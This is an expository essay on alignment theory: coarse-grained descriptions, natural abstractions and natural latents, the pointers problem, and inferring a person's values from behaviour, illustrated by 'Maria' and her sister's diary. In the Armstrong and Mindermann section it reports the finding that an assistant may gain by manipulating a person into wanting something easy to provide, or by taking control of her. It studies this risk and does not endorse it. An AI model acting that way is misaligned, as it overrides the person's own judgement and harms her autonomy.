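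A person's behaviour could be similar. Perhaps nobody could predict exactly what Maria will say at breakfast without simulating breakfast, while her friend can still be sure that she won't have read the diary.

### The map depends on the question

The map for rule 146 discards most of the detail, since seven of the eight possible blocks become 0. The discarded detail still affects the fine history. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced one short segment of a starting row with another that the map also sends to 0. The difference between the two fine histories grew without limit, while the coarse histories stayed identical. The discarded information is therefore redundant only for questions about solid blocks.

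Rule 184 is easier to picture because it is a crude model of traffic. A 1 is a car, a 0 is empty road, and a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is free. Counting the cars in each block of two gives a coarse automaton with three symbols, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. A road planner may want that description, but a driver who wants to know when she will get home can't use it, because it doesn't track individual cars.

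Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore say that the choice of coarse description is both subjective and dictated by the system. The system determines which descriptions work, and people choose among those. Many coarse descriptions of Maria may work at least roughly. One might track where she is, another how tired she is, and another what she wants, and nothing in the physics determines which of them is of interest.

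Researchers disagree about what makes a coarse description good, so even a rule of always taking the best map leaves some choice. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, looks for scales that make a causal contribution of their own, beyond compressing the scale below. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, point out that such criteria can rank the same system differently. In one of their examples, two maps each reduce a polygon with 81 corners to one with nine. The first map improves both of their measures of symmetry, while the second improves one and worsens the other. They conclude that picking the optimal map removes only part of the observer's freedom, because someone must first choose what to optimise, and there may still be more than one optimum.

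### When a coarse level is self-contained

The coarse level of rule 146 is self-contained, in that its present is enough to predict its future. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, define this property for systems that involve chance as well. Let X be the fine process and Z a coarse one computed from it. Z is informationally closed if

I(past of X; future of Z) = I(past of Z; future of Z).

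Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a level is closed, someone who knows its history can't predict its future any better by also learning all the fine details.

One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with some fixed probability, say 0.8. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the number on the left falls by one with probability 0.8 × 30/40 = 0.6 and rises by one with probability 0.8 × 10/40 = 0.2. These probabilities don't depend on which 30 molecules are on the left, so the count is closed. A coarser variable that records only which chamber is fuller is not closed, because its value is "left" whether 21 or 39 molecules are there, but it will probably change much sooner with 21.

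Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure. They group together the fine histories that give the same chances for the coarse future, then group the coarse histories in the same way. If the two groupings match, the coarse level shows every difference that matters to its own future, and it is causally closed. They prove that a level is causally closed exactly when it is informationally closed. Someone who wants to control the count in the gas can set the count and ignore which molecules are where. Rosas and colleagues compare such levels to software, since the result of adding a and b on a computer depends on a and b and not on the details of the transistors. The comparison holds for interventions only if X includes everything relevant. Otherwise, closure is only a best guess about causes.

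They also found a closed level in a simple model of memory. A Hopfield network has neurons that are either on or off, and the connections between them store several patterns. When the network starts from a noisy version of a stored pattern, it tends to settle into that pattern. Each neuron's input depends on the rest of the network only through how closely the current state resembles each stored pattern. Those resemblances therefore form a closed level, and once they are known, it doesn't matter exactly which neurons are on.

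If Maria's beliefs and wants formed a closed level, anyone who knew them could predict what she does just as well without knowing about her neurons. They probably form one only approximately, since a fever or a few drinks can change what she does without first changing her beliefs or wants. Even perfect closure wouldn't identify her values, because too many things are closed. Rosas and colleagues note that a source of pure noise is closed, and so is the map that sends every state to 1. A system can also have many closed levels, some nested inside others. Their theory can be used to show which of these carry out different computations, but not which of them describes what a person wants.

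A complete fine-grained model also does not make the levels easy to find. Rosas and colleagues stress this point, using deep learning models as their example. Their own method is hard to apply to data from large systems because it requires estimating how the system's possible histories group together.

Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, suggests looking for these patterns in a system's symmetries. If swapping some parts of a system leaves its dynamics unchanged, a description that ignores the swap is closed. In the gas, swapping any two molecules leaves the count unchanged. He tested the idea on Hopfield networks of 400 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and mirror image. Descriptions that ignored some or all of these rotations and reflections predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than arbitrary descriptions with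 the same number of states.

Maria's respect for privacy involves something like a symmetry, since she is no more willing to look through someone else's phone than to read their diary. But replacing the diary with a phone changes much else in the scene, including how her hand would move if she picked it up. And we can't say which swaps are allowed without already knowing which things are private.

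### Why prediction alone cannot select a model of people as agents

Steiner has considered how to build the intentional stance into a machine and calls the result an artificial intentional stance. The machine would model the world in terms of people and what they want, and could use that model to choose its actions. The obvious way to get such a model is to represent people as agents and train it to predict as accurately as possible.

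Steiner thinks this can't be right, because the machine already has the model of the world that predicts best. It needs a different model, the agent model, to describe things in the terms people use. If training rewards only prediction, every improvement makes the agent model more like the machine's original model.

Steiner doubts that limiting the machine's compute would solve this. People may well use the intentional stance because it is efficient, but there are other efficient ways to describe a person. He points out that the psychological models people use have changed over history, so there is room for at least that much variation. A model could also have psychological parts but none that corresponds to wanting, because several parts together fill that role, supporting or opposing one another depending on the situation. Such a model might even predict what Maria says about her wants.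 Steiner concludes that the machine needs information from people about how they understand people.

The history of psychology may be weaker evidence than he suggests. Theories about bodily humours have been abandoned, yet modern readers of the *Iliad* still understand why Achilles is angry. The practice of explaining people by what they want and believe seems much more stable than the theories about it. But people who share that practice can still disagree about what a particular person wants, as Maria's flatmate and her friend do.

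Steiner also argues that a machine can't use the stance for people and physics for everything else. The claim that you want to eat a strawberry relies on human-scale notions of "strawberry" and "eat" as well as "want". Similarly, a model that described Maria as an agent but the diary only as paper and ink would leave out what her respect for privacy is about.

### Models for changing minds

Psychologists call the everyday understanding of what others see, believe and want "theory of mind", and have mostly studied how people use it to predict behaviour. Ho, Saxe and Cushman argue in *Planning with Theory of Mind* (2022) that people also use it to work out how to change what others think and do, and that this requires a different sort of model.

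In their example, Harold likes to buy lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north car park this morning, but it has since moved to the south one. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north. She doesn't need a theory of mind, because she may simply have noticed that Harold goes wherever he last saw the truck.

Now suppose Grace wants Harold to find his lunch. He uses the south door only when the truck is in the south car park, so his using that door predicts very well where he will go. But if Grace persuades him to use it today, he will walk out and turn north, because he still believes the truck is there. She would do better to get him to look out of a south-facing window. To think of that, she needs to know that he goes north because of his belief and that seeing the truck would change it.

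If Grace also wants to keep their colleague Luke from learning where the truck is, she could announce that someone is giving away T-shirts in the south car park, knowing that Harold wants one and Luke doesn't. Records of earlier lunches probably wouldn't suggest this plan, since nobody has tried anything like it before.

Ho and colleagues accept that statistical prediction and habit are enough for much of everyday life. Planning is harder because most possible actions are useless, and the planner has to find the few that lead to an otherwise unlikely outcome. They argue that finding these actions requires a causal model with abstract parts, such as beliefs and desires, that the planner can combine in new ways.

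Their argument works best against a behavioural model that has learned only which events tend to follow which. A molecular model of Harold is already causal, since Grace could alter the simulated scene, run the model and see where he goes. But it wouldn't give her a short list of changes worth trying. There are an astronomical number of ways to rearrange the molecules in an office, and "let him see the truck" picks out a tiny fraction of them.

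So when two coarse descriptions of a person predict equally well, people still have a reason to prefer the one that is more useful for planning. But usefulness for planning is not quite the standard an assistant needs. The T-shirt plan depends on knowing what Harold wants, but it is also a lie, and Harold may care about not being lied to. Someone who only wanted to control Maria might do very well with a model of her fears and habits in which her respect for privacy was just another way to get her to do things.

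## When two models of the same world must share a concept

The molecular model, the flatmate and an engineer's network might all predict Maria well while describing her in quite different terms. An assistant that acts for Maria has to match its model's terms to the ones she thinks in, because she values things as she understands them.

Wentworth called this the pointers problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Maria's eyes receive light and her ears receive vibrations. Diaries, sisters and secrets are latent variables in her model, which means she doesn't observe them directly but infers them to explain the light and vibrations. Her values are mostly about these latent variables. She wants her sister's secrets to stay secret, and being fooled into thinking they were safe wouldn't give her that.

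Wentworth points out that people value things they will never find out about. Someone might pay a company to engrave her name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. She would mind if the engraver left her name off, even though she would never find out. People also care about strangers they never think of. Wentworth explains how this is possible by comparing a person's model of the world to a short program that can generate an endless list but computes only the items someone asks for. If Maria's values are a sum u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + u₃(X₃) + …, and her choice affects only X₃, she can compare her options using u₃(X₃) alone, without working out how good the whole world is.

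Some latent variables match nothing in the world. Suppose Maria leaves her dead grandmother's letters sealed because she thinks her grandmother's ghost would be hurt if she read them. A molecular model of the house includes the paper and ink, but no combination of molecules is the ghost. The assistant could adopt Maria's picture of the world, which would capture her values in their own terms but also bring in her mistakes. If it uses the more accurate molecular model instead, it can't define "the ghost is at peace." Wentworth asks which functions of the variables in one model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in another, and what it means for them to correspond.

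Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the essay, thought the question was important but not very new, because Peter de Blanc had described a similar problem for a single agent that changes its own model of the world. She also thought the essay neglected how people learn. In her proposal, Maria has a coarse picture of the world that she never gives up, and many hypotheses about the details. Each hypothesis comes with a map ι from its detailed states to the coarse ones. If r scores the coarse states, then r(ι(s)) scores a detailed state s, so her values apply under every hypothesis she can entertain. This explains how someone can keep their values while changing their mind about physics. But the maps are part of Maria's own hypotheses, and an engineer with only a molecular model would still have to find one.

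### Summaries of what matters far away

One reason to hope the engineer can find such a map is that Maria and the network model the same world. Under Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the world favours certain summaries, so many different kinds of mind will end up using roughly the same ones.

An abstraction, in his sense, keeps the information about a thing that helps predict what happens far away from it, and discards the rest. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict what the rest of the machine will do, an engineer usually needs only the angle through which the gear has turned. The exact positions of the atoms affect their neighbours, but noise hides the effect long before it reaches the other end of the machine. If X is the full state of the gear and Y is something distant, Y is independent of X once a good summary s(X) is known. An abstraction is natural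 if it works like this for nearly everything far away and doesn't depend much on what exactly counts as far.

A predictor with limited memory can't store every detail of one part of the world to predict another, so it benefits from keeping these summaries. Partly for this reason, Wentworth estimated in 2020 that there was about a 70 per cent chance that predictive networks would form a simple embedding of human values. He also reasoned that "human" is a natural abstraction, like "tree", and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. Much of the remaining 30 per cent reflected his uncertainty about that last step, because he had a theory of abstract objects but not of their properties.

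People usually doubt this because they see human values as an accident of evolution, a set of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replied that trees are an accident of evolution too. His reply works if the question is whether someone who studies people would need a concept of what those people value. "Maria's values" can be a good summary of Maria even if her values don't summarise anything natural about the rest of the world.

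The physical sciences have many short summaries that predict distant events. A comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth's plan for checking the conjecture, calls the social sciences a notable exception and suggests that human values are more like what those sciences study than like sleds and gears. The worry is reasonable, but a poor record of predicting societies doesn't show that individuals lack stable traits.

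### Two modellers who agree on what they see

The hypothesis is about what minds will probably do. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have since proved a narrower result about what they must do. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two modellers, Alice and Bob, who observe two things, X₁ and X₂. They might be two regions of a gas or two years of a person's life. Alice and Bob agree about how likely every combination of observations is:

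P_A(X₁, X₂) = P_B(X₁, X₂).

Two models can make identical predictions and still have completely different internal structures, a problem that Wentworth and Lorell credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising. Yet babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out its possible meanings before they heard it. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know which concepts Alice could be sure of finding in Bob's model, whatever its internal structure.

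Their answer uses two conditions. A latent variable M is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) P(X₂ | M).

A mediator therefore explains all of the dependence between the two observations. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob each have a mediator, since people usually add latent variables to a model to explain such dependence.

A latent variable R is redundant if either observation is enough to work it out. That is, there are functions g₁ and g₂ such that

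R = g₁(X₁) = g₂(X₂).

A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of its photograph, since any one patch shows the colour. Redundancy is usually only approximate in real cases, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far it falls short by H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂), the bits of uncertainty about R that remain after seeing only X₁ or only X₂.

A natural latent is a latent variable that is both a mediator and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. The temperature is redundant because you can measure it precisely in any one region. A cubic micrometre of ordinary air holds about 25 million molecules, enough to fix the temperature to about a twentieth of a degree. It is a mediator because, once you know it, you learn practically nothing about the motions of molecules in one region from their exact motions in a distant one.

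### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent variable over the same observations. The exact version has a short proof.

Suppose M is a mediator and R is redundant. Once M is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything worked out from X₁ alone is independent of anything worked out from X₂ alone. R can be worked out from either one alone, so once M is known, R is independent of itself. Learning R would then tell you nothing new about R, which is possible only if M already determines R.

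Suppose Bob has never heard of temperature and describes the gas with some other set of variables. If those variables fully explain why distant regions of the gas resemble each other, then they contain enough information to work out the temperature.

The approximate version limits how much uncertainty about R can remain:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The first term on the right measures how far M falls short of being a mediator, and the other two measure how far R falls short of being redundant. The bound follows from two inequalities. The first is that H(R | M) is at most I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | X₁). The second is that I(R; X₁ | M) is at most I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₂), because any information R shares with X₁ once M is known either comes through X₂ or is part of what X₂ leaves uncertain about R. Substituting the second into the first gives the bound. Wentworth and Lorell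 prove it with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a reply to their paper, gives another information-theoretic proof.

They test the bound on a coin. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator, because once you know it, seeing the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches will almost always have the same one.

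The two batches' medians can differ if the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the other batch's median is in serious doubt only when the bias lies in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. The uncertainty in that band is roughly one bit, which suggests an average of about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. If each batch is allowed that much error, then by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median. Carol computes her median from the first batch, so that batch leaves no uncertainty about it, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits, compared with a true figure of about 0.04.

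The coin also shows that a variable can meet one condition without meeting the other. The median is easy to read from each batch but is a poor mediator. If the first batch has 900 heads, we can expect about 900 in the second, but from the median alone we could predict only that the second will probably have more than 500. The bias is a perfect mediator, but it can't be determined exactly from either batch. Rounding the bias makes it easier to read but a worse mediator. A trait that comes in degrees, as respect for privacy presumably does, will present the same difficulty.

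### When Alice can be sure of a translation

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. To be sure that her concept is a function of his, Alice only needs to know that his model agrees with hers on the observations and explains how those observations are connected. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so the two concepts carry the same information.

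Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice's latent is a mediator and she wants a guarantee that covers every Bob, her latent must be natural. Their proof uses two latents that Bob is free to choose. He could use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant.

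This argument needs Alice's guarantee to hold for all possible Bobs, and a reader of *Natural Latents* noticed that the diagram stating the theorem shows only one. The difference matters to engineers working with one particular network, who don't need a guarantee about every network. A concept that isn't natural might still translate into theirs, but they can't infer from the theorem that it does.

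### Two years of Maria's conduct

Let X₁ be what Maria does in one year and X₂ what she does in another. Suppose Alice and Bob think she is equally likely to respect privacy or to be a snoop. Each year she has 20 chances to look at something private. She takes each chance with probability 3% if she respects privacy and 60% if she is a snoop. Nothing else links the two years.

Someone who calls her a snoop whenever she looks five or more times in a year will be wrong less than once in a thousand. One year of her conduct leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether she is a snoop, and once we know that, one year doesn't help predict the other. Her respect for privacy is therefore nearly a natural latent. Any model that makes the same predictions about her conduct and explains why the two years resemble each other must also determine whether she is a snoop, to within about 0.003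 bits.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob don't know Maria's job. She may be a hospital records clerk, who has to open thousands of patients' files every year. If she opened thousands in the first year, she will probably open thousands in the second, and knowing that she respects privacy doesn't remove this connection. A habit can also connect the two years. If Maria always leaves the house by the back door, she never passes her flatmate's desk, so she leaves the papers on it alone in both years for a reason unrelated to privacy. In either case, her respect for privacy no longer mediates between the years, so it isn't a natural latent.

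Bob's model still has to contain her respect for privacy if each year reveals it, because the main theorem requires only that Alice's concept be redundant and Bob's be a mediator. But his mediator now has to cover her job and her habits too. A natural latent over the two years, if there is one, would be a bundle of all these things. The theorem doesn't single out her respect for privacy, which Maria cares about, from other functions of the bundle, such as her job or "respects privacy or uses the back door".

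The bundle gets much larger if X₁ and X₂ include everything Maria does, because both years then also reveal her accent, her handwriting and which hand she writes with. Alice and Bob could exclude most of this by observing only how Maria treats private things, but they would first need to know which things are private. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two modellers can agree on how to divide the world into observations. For values, choosing that division may be a large part of identifying the concept.

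A job can also hide a trait. If Maria spends the second year alone at a weather station, there is nobody whose privacy she could invade, so the record of that year contains no information about her respect for privacy. Bob can still use that record as his latent. With more years to observe, the requirement is weaker. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, starts from the fact that any set of observations is independent given all but one of them. Bob could therefore use any nine years out of ten as his latent, so Alice's concept has to be recoverable from any nine, and one year at a weather station would not prevent that.

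A deeper problem arises if a timid Maria, who longs to read the diary but fears getting caught, would behave every year exactly as a respectful Maria would. The natural latent would then be "leaves private things alone". A variable that distinguished the two Marias would not be redundant, because it could not be inferred from either year.

### What the theorem leaves open

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two observations are independent once that shared value is known. Suppose Maria goes through discreet and nosy phases. She is equally likely to be in either, and each year she has a 90 per cent chance of staying in the same phase. Every combination of phases is possible across two years, so a function of the first year's phase can always equal a function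 of the second's only if both are constant, and a constant can't explain why the two years are usually alike. Approximation doesn't help much. If Alice uses the first year's phase as her latent, the second year's phase leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If she uses a constant instead, all of the 0.53 bits of information that the two years share remain unexplained.

It is also unclear how often a strict natural latent exists where a looser, stochastic one does. With a stochastic natural latent, one observation gives as much information about the latent as both together, but need not determine it. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that an approximate stochastic natural latent always comes with an approximate strict one, which would have made the stronger guarantee apply much more widely. After they posted *Natural Latents* online, they added a note that the proof had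 a fatal flaw and the problem was open. The flaw doesn't affect the theorem about mediators, because its proof doesn't use the claim.

Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem shows only that Bob's variables determine it. The exact state of the molecules in and around Maria at midnight between the two years is a mediator, because someone who knows that state can't predict the second year any better by also reading a record of the first. The state therefore determines her respect for privacy. But supervenience already implied that some function maps physical facts to her values, and the theorem doesn't identify that function.

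Suppose a trained network reads about Maria's first year, stores a summary, and predicts the second year from the summary alone. If its predictions are as good as possible, the summary is a mediator, and it must determine whatever each year on its own reveals about her, including her respect for privacy. This holds even if nobody gave the network a notion of privacy. It is a stronger claim than saying that her values are somewhere in a simulation of the whole house.

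The information could still be very hard to extract. The product of two large primes determines both of them, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from it. Bob's summary could in principle make Maria's traits just as hard to recover, and the part that concerns privacy won't be labeled. Wentworth and Lorell accept a similar difficulty in communication. Two agents who use words for natural latents can translate in principle, but they still have to work out which word goes with which latent, and that is hard.

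Two properties of natural latents give some reason to expect networks not to scramble. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains all its information, and it is also the largest redundant latent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that a system will tend to represent natural latents if it has to pass predictions through a narrow channel or cope with the loss of any one input. They present this as an intuition, not a theorem. Researchers can measure whether networks in fact converge on the same concepts.

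*Natural abstractions*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the theory. It lists Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation* as another theory of concepts. Most replies to the 2025 theorem correct its presentation or offer other proofs, and none refutes it. Whether values meet the theorem's conditions is a harder question.

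### The things people care about, and caring about them

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that the claim to which Wentworth had given 70 per cent was ambiguous. He agreed that learning systems tend to find some patterns rather than others. But he thought which patterns they find depends on the learner as well as the world, because learners have built-in expectations, such as that patterns recur and stay in one place. He also thought naturalness comes in degrees. For example, people can form the concept "a head or a thumb, but no other part of the body", but it would hardly ever occur to them.

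Byrnes then distinguished two possible meanings of "human values". One is human values as an ideal philosopher would define them after very long reflection. Byrnes doubted that this was a natural abstraction in any useful sense, since he could look at ten examples of it and not know what they had in common.

The other is human values as people use the phrase. Byrnes thought the hypothesis was unnecessary here, because a system trained on human language will have processed the phrase many times and formed concepts around it. Engineers could give the system the phrase and see which parts of the network respond, although he didn't expect that to work well because people use the phrase in contradictory ways. He expected that a machine which maximised "human values" as the phrase is used in the average YouTube video would produce a lot of showy virtue and loyalty to one's own group, and do little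 to make the world better.

Wentworth largely agreed. He was fairly confident that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that values themselves are, for the reasons Byrnes had given. In another exchange that year, he said that his 70 per cent estimate had been for the inputs together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that he would now put it at 85 per cent or more. In 2020 he had given the estimate for something slightly different, a simple embedding of human values, and he later said that his essay had explained the distinction badly.

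In Maria's case, the inputs include diaries, sisters and secrets. Someone predicting what happens in her house over many years would struggle without these concepts. The value is how much she cares that secrets stay secret, and when something else matters more to her. Her flatmate and her oldest friend both know what a secret is but disagree about whether she would protect one when someone is in danger. Sharing the inputs lets them describe their disagreement in the same terms, but doesn't settle it.

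Wentworth doubted that values are natural mainly because of differences between cultures. Such differences need not show that the inputs are unnatural. He gave the example of people who have never seen snow. They have no concept of it, but if they moved somewhere snowy they would recognise it at once as a kind of thing. Similarly, a newcomer to Maria's country might quickly learn what people there keep private, and still find it odd that they mind so much. What people mind also depends on their instincts and upbringing, so a learner without those couldn't expect to arrive at the same values by studying the world in general. It would have to get the details from evidence about people.

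The pointers problem is therefore probably easier for what Maria's values are about than for the values themselves. If her respect for privacy shows up in every year of her life, the theorem gives some reason to expect that good models of her will contain it, but no reason to expect that they will contain what she would conclude after long reflection. Neither year of her conduct reveals that conclusion, so Alice and Bob could agree on everything she does and explain it completely without needing to include that conclusion in either model.

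## Inferring values from complete behaviour

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about what Bob's model must contain, but someone still has to find Maria's values in it. A more direct approach is to ignore the inside of the model and infer her values from what she does. Christiano asked how far this approach could go without practical limits. In his "easy goal inference problem", a researcher has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of a person's responses, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, in any reasonable form.

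If each of Maria's observations were the answer to a yes-or-no question, a table covering every possible sequence of a hundred observations would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that read a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to read them all. Christiano called the problem easy because he assumed that we already have the complete table. Every row is correct, including those for devices that nobody has invented and for the night when Maria is sure that nobody will find out what she does. The table also includes her answers to questions, since speaking is behaviour, but somebody would still have to judge when to believe them.

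### Wants and mistakes

An assistant with only the table could imitate Maria perfectly, even forgetting her sister's birthday in exactly the years she would have. To do better than her, it has to treat some rows as mistakes, and the table doesn't mark which ones. Christiano therefore regards the model of a person's mistakes as the main part of the problem, because it determines which behaviour the assistant should keep and which it should correct.

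The usual machine learning methods can't supply this model, because they score a model by its accuracy, and a perfectly accurate model would only imitate the person. Asking what the human brain is optimising doesn't help either. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what Maria wants. He expects that describing how people depart from rationally pursuing their goals would be about as hard as describing all their behaviour.

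Christiano accepts that the problem is manageable in narrow tasks such as driving across town, where the person's goal is obvious and their errors are small and simple. Designing a city or running a company is different because the consequences affect every part of people's lives. He suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

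### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this difficulty into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They work in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers infer an agent's goals from its actions. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1. The planner is the rule by which the person turns a reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. Its output is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A situation can include everything that has happened so far, so π can be Christiano's table. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

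Suppose Maria chooses tea over coffee this morning. At least four pairs are compatible with that choice:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Make tea |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Make coffee |
| Takes tea, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Takes whichever jar is at the front, which today is tea | 0 | 1 | Make coffee |

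More observations can rule out the last pair. If Maria still takes tea when the coffee jar is at the front, the position of the jars doesn't explain her choice. But the other three pairs can be made to fit any behaviour. The perfectly rational pair fits if the reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else. The perfectly anti-rational pair fits if the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. The indifferent pair fits if every reward is 0 and the planner follows the table by reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate.

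Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore the rewards. Without some assumption about the planner, the complete table of behaviour rules out no values.

This is a problem for an assistant that has to act. If it makes tea, and tea is worth −1 to Maria and coffee 1, it loses 2 compared with the best choice. If it tosses a coin to decide, its worst expected loss falls to 1, and no other strategy can lower it further. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved a general version of this result, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its expected loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

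### The same pairs with the diary

Suppose Maria's table shows that she doesn't read her sister's diary, even when she is certain nobody would find out, and that she looks through her partner's phone when she feels insecure.

Under the perfectly rational pair, she wants to do exactly what she does. She values her sister's privacy but also values going through the phone, so a helpful assistant would unlock it for her. Under the anti-rational pair, she wants to read the diary and leave the phone alone, but always does the opposite, so a helpful assistant would read the diary aloud to her. Under the indifferent pair, she passes over the diary by reflex and prefers no outcome to any other, so nothing anyone does can help her.

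Her friend would give a different account, probably that Maria respects privacy but sometimes gives in to insecurity. In this account, the diary is evidence about her rewards and the phone is evidence about her planner. Someone who thought couples should have no secrets might count the phone as evidence about her rewards too.

The behaviour is also consistent with a timid Maria who longs to read the diary but fears getting caught. She leaves it shut even in the rows where she knows she is safe, but a flaw in her planner could explain this, if she never quite shakes off the feeling that someone is watching. The hypothesis isn't silly, because some people are like that.

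The table also covers what Maria would do after being manipulated. A month of false hints that her sister was plotting against her might get her to read the diary. Under the perfectly rational pair, she wants to read it in those circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant which gives such a reading even a small probability may gain by manipulating her into wanting something easy to provide, as long as this does little harm to the values she more likely holds. Even an assistant with the right values could gain by taking control, since it could make Maria pursue those values more effectively than she does. They admit that their formalism doesn't yet capture her interest in making up her own mind.

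### Why preferring simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this principle doesn't rule out the theory that Maria always does the opposite of what she wants, even though that theory seems contrived.

They measure the complexity of an object by K, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any compatible pair gives the policy as soon as one applies its planner to its reward function, which takes very little code. So for every compatible pair,

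K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

Each degenerate pair, in turn, takes only a few lines to build from the policy. For the perfectly rational pair, the reward function runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches, and the planner goes through the actions and keeps the one with the highest reward. So

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant.

Together, these mean that no compatible pair is much simpler than the degenerate ones. If the shortest program for Maria's policy took a billion bits and the extra lines took a few hundred, the simplest compatible pair would be at most a few hundred bits shorter than a degenerate one.

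Another account makes the same predictions as the friend's, but in it Maria hates everything the friend thinks she values. This account reverses the sign of every reward and uses a planner −p that reverses the signs again before planning, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The resulting program is about as long as the friend's.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the friend's whole account. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the few extra lines add little to the program's length.

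Simplicity still doesn't identify the right pair when it counts running time as well as length. The indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy itself. In the perfectly rational pair, a basic planner runs the policy once for every available action, but a planner that can read the reward function's code can run the policy just once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that treats Maria as indifferent in some situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

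So the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity. A preference for simplicity will mislead us only if the sensible pair is well above that minimum, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but don't prove. Their main reason is that a sensible pair contains a lot of information about mistakes. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair for those people has to specify how large the effect is for each of them, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this, because they describe a person who never errs or always errs.

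People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which judgements differed between and within cultures, and in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Two sensible observers with the same table could therefore write down different pairs, and the information that distinguishes those pairs can't come from the table.

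### Could the sensible pair be the simplest?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress, objected in 2019 that the argument depends on its unproved half. Maria's behaviour is very complex, so the friend's account of her may be very complex too and still be the shortest way to generate it. Perhaps the shortest program for her policy consists of a planner and a set of wants. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, so it would then contain the friend's account plus some extra lines, making it slightly longer. That can be enough to favour the friend's account, because under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves the probability of a hypothesis, and twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely.

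He also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain events with initial conditions and laws. One could instead propose that the universe began as an empty void and that its only law is a list of everything that happens next. This theory is barely longer than the shortest description of the events, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to finding Maria's policy. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power would eventually finish, but someone who had Maria's complete policy would still have to separate her wants from her mistakes. Kokotajlo answered that physicists who already knew every event would still want the laws, to say what would have happened in other circumstances. Armstrong's argument seems stronger, since Maria's table already covers what she would have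 done in other circumstances but still doesn't separate her wants from her mistakes.

Armstrong also compared the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures has to be longer than a file that unpacks into just one. The friend's account unpacks into both Maria's policy and verdicts on which of her actions are mistakes. It must be longer than the policy unless those verdicts follow from the policy in some simple way. Kokotajlo thought this assumed the point in dispute. Armstrong granted that a simple way might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence against it.

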